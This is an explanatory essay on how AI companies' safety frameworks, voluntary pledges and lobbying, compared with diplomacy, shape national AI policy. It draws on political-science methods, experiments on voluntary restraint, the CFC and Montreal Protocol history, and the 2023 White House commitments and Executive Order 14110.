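# How company safety practices and advocacy shape national AI policy, compared with diplomacy

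## What counts as influence on national AI policy

Since 2023, governments have been trying to decide what rules to set for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Amid some early alarm, OpenAI called for government licensing of powerful models, the European Union reworked its draft AI Act to cover generative systems, and governments met in Britain for the first AI safety summit. The alarm later faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and company proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by mid-2026 the US federal government was actively opposing state laws on frontier AI and the summits had moved on to investment and adoption, though new model capabilities were reviving concern about risk.

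Someone who wants better national rules can press companies to behave differently, press legislators directly, or work through diplomacy between governments. It is hard to tell which of these changes the law, because all three can affect the same bill. For example, a company may publish a safety practice, a summit may endorse it, and a bill may then adopt it, while the same company's lobbyists work to weaken that bill.

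### Who is pushing, and on whom

Company safety practice is what a developer does about the dangers of its own models, such as testing them, guarding them against theft, holding back a release, and publishing its findings. Developers now describe much of this in a safety framework, a published document stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels the company to keep, such as the promises on testing and security that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Codification happens when legislators write into law a practice that some companies already follow.

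Outside pressure on companies comes from employees, researchers, investors and campaigners who want more transparency, more safety spending or prompter reporting of failures. It affects the law only indirectly, and it can change a company's policy without producing a law that keeps the change in place. In the February 2025 essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford recounts how Google gave up AI for weapons and surveillance in 2018 after its employees protested, then formally dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

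Companies also lobby for themselves. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, as an important channel. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers see as the problem and as a normal solution. Some of the experts counted safety frameworks and voluntary commitments as agenda-setting, so safety practice and lobbying can overlap. The distinction still matters because a company can publish a good safety framework and lobby against a law that would require one. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

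Diplomatic engagement is action between governments meant to change what states do: summits, bilateral talks, treaties, trade pressure.

### From a company's practice to a law

The most straightforward form of influence is legislators copying company practice. Legislators who want to regulate something new can take wording from a company's safety framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal for legislators, while several states were debating their bills. Those bills centred on requiring developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks, duties that leading developers had already taken on in some form. CSIS found that state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

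Company practice also helps counter the objection that nobody could comply, because it shows legislators that a requirement is workable and roughly what it costs. Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their trade associations and regulators later built on them. As he concedes, though, aviation had decades to do this, and AI may not.

Companies sometimes influence policy through the information they provide. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, until then firmly deregulatory, briefly explored pre-release government review of such models, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme.

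A company can also influence policy by publicly disagreeing with the rest of its industry. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. If that is right, a large developer's support for a bill carries extra weight, since opponents can no longer claim that the whole industry finds the bill unworkable. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey of company positions, recorded such a split over federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. American frontier developers other than Anthropic supported preemption even without an adequate federal framework to replace state law.

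Companies can also strengthen the case for law by breaking their promises, but only if someone is checking. CSIS cites the poor grades an outside tracker gave most companies on their 2024 Seoul summit commitments as a reason to move to binding rules.

Company practices can also make regulation less likely. One way is forestalling, in which demand for a law weakens because companies appear to be dealing with the problem themselves. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, could not say whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation. Making a promise may be enough to forestall a law, even if the promise isn't kept. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, go further and argue that techniques which companies present as answers to safety and privacy concerns also serve to influence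 the law. Forestalling is hard to study because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no drafts behind, so researchers have had to turn to experiments on other industries.

Lobbying against particular provisions is easier to trace. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first required third-party audits, in which an outside body with access to a developer's records checks the developer's safety claims. The requirement met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text.

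### From one government to another

Diplomacy influences national AI policy in its own ways. Governments can agree on definitions, so that "frontier model" or "serious incident" means the same thing in several legal systems. They can found institutions whose expertise legislators draw on, as Britain and the United States did with their AI safety institutes around the time of the 2023 summit. Reciprocal promises, in which each government binds itself because the other does, can ease the fear that a country which restrains its own developers will hand the lead to a rival. A government can also press another to change its rules by using tariffs or by offering or withholding market access or advanced chips.

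All of these require further action at home. A communiqué doesn't change any company's legal duties until a legislature or regulator acts on it, and national politics can prevent that.

Governments also imitate each other's policies, and diplomacy can easily get the credit. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 identified the most powerful models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to CSIS, that threshold remains the reference point for most American state bills and served as a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, who set a lower one. No treaty was involved, but the order came out within days of the Bletchley summit, and the timing alone could lead someone to credit the summit.

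### How to tell whether influence happened

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. So the outcome has to match what the actor wanted, and the actor has to have helped bring it about. A match is fairly easy to observe, but the actor's contribution is hard to establish.

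One way to look for a match is to compare texts, and Costa, Gilmore and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance*, give a worked example. They took eight tobacco industry documents and scored them 0, took five documents from health organisations and scored them 1, and then asked where successive versions of the EU's Tobacco Products Directive fell between the two. Their program scores each word *w* by the company it keeps, and each draft *v* by its words:

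$$S_w=\sum_r P(r\mid w)\,A_r \qquad\qquad \omega_v=\sum_w F_{wv}\,S_w$$

Here *A<sub>r</sub>* is the score given to reference document *r*, *P(r|w)* is the probability that someone who has just read the word *w* is reading document *r*, and *F<sub>wv</sub>* is the word's share of the draft. The root "econom" made up 0.14% of the words in tobacco documents on average and 0.05% in health documents. With one document on each side at those rates, the root would score 0.05/(0.05 + 0.14), or about 0.26, so a draft that uses it often scores closer to the industry end.

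After rescaling, the European Commission's 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, its 2012 proposal 0.45 and the final 2014 law 0.40, which means the drafts moved towards the industry's vocabulary. Some of the first drop may come from comparing a short consultation paper with a long legal text, but the later drop, between two versions of a law, is harder to explain that way. Even so, the scores show only an association, because officials who had independently come to worry about the economy would have produced the same drift.

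A researcher can also trace a provision from draft to draft, looking for who asked for the change, whom they met and how officials responded. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015) traces the same law using 581 documents from freedom of information requests and 28 leaked from Philip Morris International. Few people studying AI laws have comparable evidence. Dür warns that tracing tends to understate influence, because private lobbying leaves gaps in the record that a strict researcher treats as no influence. Comparing outcomes with what each group wanted tends to overstate it, because a group gets credit for results that were coming anyway. He recommends using both methods.

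Neither establishes what would have happened otherwise. A company that dislikes the final law may still have prevented one it would have disliked much more. A bill that passes without opposition may have been contested earlier, before anyone published a draft. Dür also gives a diplomatic example, in which a method that measured how close each country's position was to the 1992 climate convention ranked the United States well below the EU and Japan. Countries with extreme positions score badly on such a measure, however much they move the result toward their position.

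For AI laws, two checks are often possible. One is whether a clause appeared in a draft before or after companies adopted the practice it covers. The other is to compare places where the same companies lobbied. For example, Illinois kept a mandatory third-party audit that New York had dropped, so industry opposition alone does not determine whether an audit requirement stays in a law.

### Ways to get it wrong

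In AI policy, the most important error in judging influence is to assume that one document produced another when both had a common cause. Company safety frameworks, state laws and the EU's code of practice look alike, which CSIS describes as "coevolution" because the same small group of people worked on all of them. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, supported California's failed bill S.B. 1047 and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. The same companies also commented in each of these processes. Matching text in a safety framework and a statute may therefore mean only that both drew on the same advisers.

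People's own accounts don't settle who influenced a policy either. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to impress members and clients, while officials like to say that nobody influenced them. In Dür's account of European trade policy, campaigners complain that business has all the power and business lobbyists complain about the campaigners. Official citations are a weak guide too, because agencies often cite a comment in order to reject it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 854 American federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

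A count of lobbying activity also does not measure its effect. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of industry tactics in 100 news articles, but they state that they were not measuring how far capture occurs. Some groups get what they want with hardly any lobbying, a pattern that *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) aims to study.

Finally, a law may only record what firms already do. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies may want such a law because it forces competitors up to their level while they avoid new costs themselves. The law may then change little at the firms that inspired it, even though it looks like a success for safety practice. It could still change what other firms do. In 2025, an index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, found that only three of seven leading firms reported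 substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Firms also cannot drop a legal duty the way Google dropped its promise.

### Why American state laws belong here

Although a California statute is not national policy, it can have effects beyond the state, because a safety framework that a developer must publish there is available to everyone. The United States had no general federal law on frontier AI when CSIS finished its review in June 2026, and most of the leading developers are American.

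State laws also shape what Congress writes. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, bases its frontier AI provisions on duties that states had already established. It would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Because a federal law can both copy a state law and override it, it is important to ask what a given case of influence achieved.

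### Enactment, strength, durability, enforcement

Whether a law passes is one outcome. S.B. 1047 got through California's legislature, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Another measure of influence is how much the law demands, which depends on what it is compared with. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that provision. The signed law is weak compared with that draft, but it is an advance for a state that previously had no such statute. Comparing the law with what companies were already doing is usually the most informative, because it shows whether the law created new duties or only codified existing practice.

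How long influence lasts is a separate matter. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was issued, but its computing threshold remained in the state bills. A company can likewise continue a practice after the law that copied it is repealed, or drop the practice while the law is still in force.

Enforcement is the outcome with the least evidence so far. When Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, no regulator in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI, so the experts reasoned from older technology. One cited racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook and said rules had gone unenforced online for as long as ten years because the authorities did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

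## What other industries show about voluntary restraint and law

AI regulators have barely begun to enforce anything, but companies in older industries have been promising to restrain themselves for decades, often while legislators were deciding whether to force them. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite an estimate that private certification schemes govern 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries. Companies adopted these schemes at least partly under pressure from campaigners. Researchers disagree about whether voluntary restraint makes a law more or less likely. The effect seems to depend largely on how many companies take part and how far the law would go beyond what they already do.

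### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money, so citizens do it only if they expect a large enough improvement. A company that fears a law can therefore make enough of the improvement voluntarily that the rest is no longer worth a campaign. Economists call this kind of forestalling "preemption", which is unrelated to federal law displacing state law.

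The idea adapts the economics of market entry, in which an incumbent firm normally keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable. Here the company keeps citizens out of politics by making them better off.

The argument fits in one line. Suppose a law is worth *B* to its supporters, voluntary measures have already given them *v* of that, a campaign costs *c*, and it succeeds with probability *p*. Supporters campaign only if

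$$p\,(B-v) > c$$

and the smallest concession that makes a campaign not worth its cost is

$$v^{*}=B-\frac{c}{p}$$

In an invented example, a law is worth 100 to its supporters, and a campaign for it costs 40 and has an even chance of success. The expected gain is 50, so they campaign. If companies then volunteer measures worth 21, the law would add only 79, the expected gain falls to 39.5, and the campaign stops. Any measures worth more than 20 would have this effect, so the companies can avoid the law by giving up about a fifth of what it was worth to supporters.

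On these numbers, the supporters are better off. They keep 21 without campaigning, whereas they could have expected 10 from the campaign (50 minus 40). People who wanted the law just as much but were leaving the campaigning to others are worse off, because they could have expected 50 and now get 21.

The result changes if the voluntary measures also affect the campaign's chance of success, for instance by showing that a practice is workable. If they raise that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected gain is 0.8 × 79, or 63.2, and the campaign resumes. The companies would now have to volunteer measures worth 50 to stop it. The same practice can therefore either forestall a law or help to pass it, depending on whether its larger effect is to reduce what the law would add or to improve the law's chances.

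The formula also covers lobbying. If lobbyists can lower the campaign's chance of success from 0.5 to just under 0.4, the campaign is no longer worthwhile and the companies don't need to volunteer anything. This may help explain why some companies publish safety practices while lobbying against bills.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied data on toxic chemical releases. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases as the threat increased. That is decent evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show that the cuts prevented one.

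Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add activists who can organise boycotts and a regulator who may or may not be present, and let the players try to outwait each other. Without a regulator, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely, and the possibility of self-regulation helps activists and hurts the company. With a regulator, Egorov and Harstad find the reverse. The company restrains itself to head off public rules, while activists start and continue boycotts because these make public rules more likely.

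No regulator was about to act when Google's employees protested in 2018, and in this model pressure under those conditions can win a change in company policy. If a regulator were ready to act, the same pressure could produce a law. In the published version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves society the administrative costs of public regulation but leads to delays. Egorov and Harstad (2017) consider their predictions consistent with the greater use of self-regulation and activism in the United States and of public regulation in Europe, though many other differences between the two could produce that pattern.

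Companies sometimes want the law, contrary to the assumption in both models. Dana and Nadler note that some firms may adopt stricter and more expensive measures than the law requires to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues attributed the same motive to large AI companies.

### Asking voters, activists and officials

Whether voluntary action by companies forestalls a law depends on how people who might demand one react. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using survey experiments on environmental rules. They surveyed 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group; 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition; 1,708 members of the American public; and two samples of government officials (923 and 608). The officials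 were a select group, since fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the survey, and at least three-quarters of those who did worked in local government (*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018).

Participants first gave their opinion on a strict law, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then read about a voluntary measure and gave their opinion again. The researchers varied whether all or only half of the companies in the industry had agreed to the measure, and whether it was strong or weak. For cars, the law would have required every new car to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020, while the strong pledge was 50 and the weak pledge was 40. Existing rules already required fleets to average 38 or 39, so the weak pledge offered very little.

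The table gives the change in support for the law on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents answered questions about several issues in turn, and the ranges show how the estimate varied between the first issue and the later ones.

| Group | All firms, strong measure | All firms, weak measure | Half of firms, strong measure | Half of firms, weak measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −21 to −20 | −16 to −13 | −3 to −2 | −3 to −1 |
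| Petition signers | −19 to −17 | −13 to −10 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, first sample | −12 to −11 | −10 to −7 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

The share of the industry that took part mattered far more than the strength of the promise. A weak promise by every company reduced support for the law much more than a strong promise by half of them. Members of the public also reacted more to promises that covered the whole industry, but they did not distinguish between strong and weak ones.

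In the second sample of officials, support for the law fell further as more companies took part. It fell by 1 to 4 points when half or just over half of companies took part, 4 or 5 points at 75% participation, 7 to 11 at 95%, and 12 to 16 at 100%. So a few holdouts can undo a good part of the benefit to the industry. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz made a stronger claim in their 2017 working paper, reporting an effect only when nearly all companies joined. In the published article, they say the effect was strongest when all companies joined.

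Malhotra (2019) reports simulations, based on the research, of how such shifts could affect political outcomes. The side that wanted regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company adopted weak measures, and 4% when every company adopted strong ones. The paper concludes that industry-wide greenwashing, meaning environmental claims that exaggerate what a company is doing, may be effective. Going from survey answers to political victories is a big step, though, because the respondents took the promises as given and heard no lobbyists or journalists dispute them.

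### When the result shrinks or reverses

Kim, Macey and Underhill were more sceptical in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, a summary of their research for Harvard's corporate governance forum. They ran two preregistered experiments, committing to their methods in advance, with a sample of more than 2,800 people designed to represent the American population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on bottle deposit laws. Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the laws. It improved the company's reputation for morality and credibility, but did not make people more willing to follow its advice on a bill.

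The researchers chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, for the second experiment because Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest drop in support for regulation on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts on the issue, with an endorsement from Friends of the Earth, an environmental non-profit. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared groups, and by about 5 when they compared each person's answers before and after.

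What I find most useful here, if one may put it so, is the pair of opposing reactions that the researchers measured.

Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and those who believed this tended to support regulation more. Participants who read about the efforts also thought the problem was already on its way to being fixed, a belief that tended to go with less support for regulation. These patterns closely match the worked example, where a voluntary measure can improve a law's chances but also reduce how much the law would add.

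Most of this doesn't contradict Malhotra and colleagues, because Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies and even half an industry had barely moved opinion in the earlier experiments. The direct conflict comes from a third test, in which Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with a promise from the whole industry and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether the information had registered, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant. This seriously weakens the claim that companies can easily talk the general public out of a law. It doesn't affect the results for activists and officials, because Kim and colleagues tested only the public.

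The effect also depends on what the law would require. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went far beyond what the companies had promised, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted, such as selling cage-free eggs. In two studies, they found that company announcements can increase public support for such laws, though the effect varies with people's politics. Once a company has stopped selling eggs from caged hens, a law against selling them may look less radical, while a much stricter law may look less necessary.

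*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested whether exposing companies' hollow promises restores demand for regulation, using a representative sample of 2,112 people of voting age in Switzerland. Some read a neutral text, some read about voluntary efforts by retailers to cut plastic waste or by car importers to cut emissions, and some read about those efforts followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The accusation substantially reduced belief that the voluntary measures were effective, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral text.

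Compared with the neutral text, the accusation had no significant overall effect on support for mandatory reporting or for direct limits on plastic and on petrol and diesel cars. Among people asked about car importers, support for mandatory reporting rose by 0.24 points, but the evidence for this increase is weak. One possible reason for the lack of an overall effect is that many respondents already wanted strict rules on plastic, which left little room for support to rise.

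Differences between respondents may help explain why the experiments disagree. In Kolcava's sample, left-leaning respondents and those who cared most about the environment became less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary efforts, while support among right-leaning respondents, if anything, rose slightly. Malhotra and colleagues likewise found their largest effects among environmental activists. Voluntary measures may forestall a law mostly by weakening support among people who already want it. Part of this effect could arise because strong supporters have more room to lower their support, but it would still matter politically because they are the people who run campaigns. Kolcava recommends relying on organised petitions and campaigns rather than on broad swings in public opinion.

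### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

Historical cases can show how a law develops from the first warning to enactment, which experiments can't. The protection of the ozone layer is the best-known case in which company conduct, domestic law and diplomacy all played a part, and it lasted long enough to show how they affected one another.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. There was no agreed test for credible evidence, so DuPont could judge the evidence itself.

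Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to restrict. Consumers began to avoid CFC sprays, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its own. Oregon passed the first state ban the same year. Federal agencies banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978. By then sales had fallen sharply and other propellants were readily available, so the ban met less resistance than it would have a few years earlier. Voluntary changes by some companies seem to have made the law easier to pass, but those companies were buying CFCs, and the companies that made them were still fighting regulation.

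The aerosol ban then reduced the pressure to regulate other uses of CFCs. CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents remained legal, and their use kept growing. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested limits on these uses in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. The Reagan administration did not pursue the limits, and DuPont wound down its search for substitutes. This looks a lot like the forestalling described in the models, except that a partial law, rather than a voluntary promise, reduced the pressure for further regulation.

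Diplomacy was also making little progress. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. In the talks, each side wanted other countries to adopt its own existing law. The United States and its allies proposed restrictions on aerosols. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which left its producers plenty of room to grow.

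In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act under the Clean Air Act, and a settlement set deadlines for the agency to decide on domestic rules. International scientific assessments found that continued growth in CFC use would cause serious ozone loss. In September 1986, the industry alliance supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity, and DuPont backed worldwide limits on emissions. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

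A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. DuPont still did not support going further. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and by the end of the month DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs.

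That August, the EPA issued rules to carry out the treaty. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, and in November Congress wrote a phase-out into the Clean Air Act. American law also went beyond the treaty by setting an end date for some substitutes that still damage ozone, though less severely.

### Who gets the credit for Montreal

Historians and participants disagree about how much the companies mattered. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), stress DuPont's commercial interest. CFCs were a cheap commodity with modest profits, while substitutes would be more expensive and only a few large chemical companies could make them. A global limit would therefore create a market that suited DuPont. European negotiators suspected this motive at the time, and some believed that American companies already had substitutes ready.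 That belief went too far, since DuPont had cut back its research and expected to need another five years, but DuPont could have seen that a limit would benefit it even without a finished product.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives more weight to diplomacy and to the threat of American regulation in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). American producers had lost their aerosol market in 1978 while their European competitors kept theirs, and did not want that to happen again. The EPA was under a court-backed deadline, so they could expect some domestic rule, and an international agreement would ensure that their competitors faced one too. On this account, DuPont changed its position partly because of domestic law, or at least the prospect of it.

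Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) emphasises expert assessment. Scientific assessments narrowed the argument over whether CFCs were dangerous, and after 1987 technical panels, with many members from industry, repeatedly found that users could give up CFCs faster than expected. Engineers who had to replace CFCs in their own factories supplied the evidence that let governments tighten the treaty, which is a different form of company influence from lobbying or public promises.

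The expected domestic benefits could also explain why the United States acted on CFCs, even without persuasive diplomats or helpful companies. Cass Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American government expected the benefits of controlling CFCs, mostly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the costs, even if the United States acted alone. This gave it good reason to act whatever DuPont did.

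The order of events supports a fairly modest view of voluntary restraint. DuPont made its promise in 1975 and acted on it thirteen years later, after a treaty had already required large cuts. In 1986 it supported only limits on growth, which were much weaker than the cuts governments agreed to the following year. That change in position still mattered, because it split American producers from the European ones who opposed deep cuts and let American officials negotiate without opposition from their own industry. DuPont's 1988 decision also came two years before governments agreed in London to a full phase-out. It must have been harder to argue there that the world could not manage without CFCs when the largest producer was already planning to stop making them.

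Diplomacy provided some assurance that competitors abroad would face the same limits, which neither DuPont nor Congress could have done alone. It did not replace domestic law, which helped move the treaty forward. American regulators could already restrict CFCs under a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, and the threat that they would do so helped persuade American companies to negotiate. The treaty then gave Congress a standard to write into law and go beyond.

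### What carries over to AI

Some of this applies well to AI. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a handful now train the most capable AI models, so one company's change of position can break up an apparent industry consensus. Companies in both industries also worry about rules that bind them but not their competitors. American state laws could affect AI companies as the EPA's deadline affected DuPont, by making some regulation likely enough that they start asking for a uniform version. They might not ask for a strong one. DuPont wanted a limit on growth in CFCs, and an AI developer facing several state laws may want a weak federal law that overrides them.

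DuPont's promise to stop if the evidence was good enough also loosely resembles a modern AI safety framework. A good framework is more specific, but the company usually still judges whether its model has reached the threshold, just as DuPont judged the science.

CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company could expect to sell their replacements to the same customers. By contrast, frontier models are the core business of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no substitute product that would become more valuable if a law restricted those models. A developer with expensive safety practices might gain from a law that made its rivals match them. That gives it a reason to support rules about as strict as its own practices, but much less reason to support anything that would slow it down.

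AI also differs from CFCs in who can gather evidence of danger. Scientists with no stake in CFCs could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites, and the companies couldn't stop them. Much of what is known about dangerous AI capabilities comes from tests that developers run on their own models, or from outsiders to whom developers have given access. Disclosure rules therefore matter more for AI than they did for CFCs, and AI companies have more control over when others learn of a danger.

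A treaty on AI would also be harder to enforce by the same means. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of refrigerant, but people can copy a trained model as a file or use it over the internet from another country. The main disagreement in 1987 was between the United States and its European allies, who had plenty of practice settling trade disputes, whereas the most important AI rivalry is between the United States and China.

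Malhotra and colleagues identified participation by nearly everyone as a condition for forestalling regulation. Because there are few frontier AI developers, this condition is unusually easy to meet, and seven companies were enough for the White House commitments of 2023. It is also easy to break, because a single company that conspicuously refuses makes up a large share of the industry. If their results for officials apply to AI at all, a promise that every leading developer signs would threaten a strict bill more than a much better promise from two or three of them. Dana and Nadler's results suggest that the same promise could help a bill that merely copies it. So company practice should help most with laws that require published frameworks and testing, and may do the most harm to provisions that go further, such as mandatory outside audits.

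## The 2023 company pledges and the American executive order

In the summer of 2023 the Biden administration had no AI statute to enforce and little prospect of getting one soon, so it asked companies to make voluntary commitments. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May. On July 21 those four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

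In the full text of the pledges, the White House's roughly three-page *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep their promises in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause gives no date and does not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether they met this test. The administration called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The White House's fact sheet on the pledges, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced that the administration was already developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

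The promises were also narrower than they appeared, because those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. A company could therefore sign without promising to test anything it was already selling. For the September signatories, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model, presumably because some of them might never build a model more powerful than GPT-4.

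### Which promises became duties

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The White House (2023) described it as building on the work that led to the companies' pledges. A president can impose duties on companies only if a statute already gives him the power. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence.

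*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The table compares each promise with what the order did about it.

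| What companies promised in 2023 | What the order required |
|---|---|
| To test models with internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws | Companies had to report their test results to the government |
| To share information about risks with governments and other companies | Companies had to report to the government, but not to each other |
| To protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model | Companies had to report who held the weights and how they protected them |
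| To reward outsiders who find flaws | No reporting duty |
| To help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | The Commerce Department had to write guidance, with no duty on companies |
| To publish reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | Companies had to report to the government, but not to the public |
| To prioritise research on risks to society | No reporting duty |
| To build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Federal support for research, with no duty on companies |

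The order turned about half of the promises into reporting duties. It set no minimum standard for protecting weights, so a developer could comply by reporting that its security was poor. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, companies had to hand over the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on certain dangers, but a company that ran no tests had no results to report. The interim list of dangers closely matched the pledges: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect the outside world, and models that copy themselves. It omitted bias and discrimination, which the companies had also promised to test for.

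Other parts of the order had no counterpart in the pledges. Developers had to tell the government about planned training runs, and anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Company safety practice can't explain these provisions, which look more like the work of officials worried about foreign adversaries.

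The order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations applied until the Commerce Department set its own definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. A cluster counted if it could theoretically perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, and at that speed it would reach the general threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}}=10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

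These thresholds left out most commercial AI, though the White House seems to have told journalists otherwise. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites a press report in which a White House spokesperson said the mandate was enforceable and covered all future commercial AI models in the United States.

The duties took effect. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published that January, reported that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. This is the administration's own account of its success, and outsiders can't check it because the developers' reports went only to the government.

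### What outlasted the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because it came from the order and had no statute of its own.

The company pledges outlasted the order, at least formally, because nobody withdrew them. The White House had evidently not treated the order as the regulation that would replace the pledges, since it got Apple to sign them nine months after Biden signed the order. State bills also continued to use the order's computing threshold.

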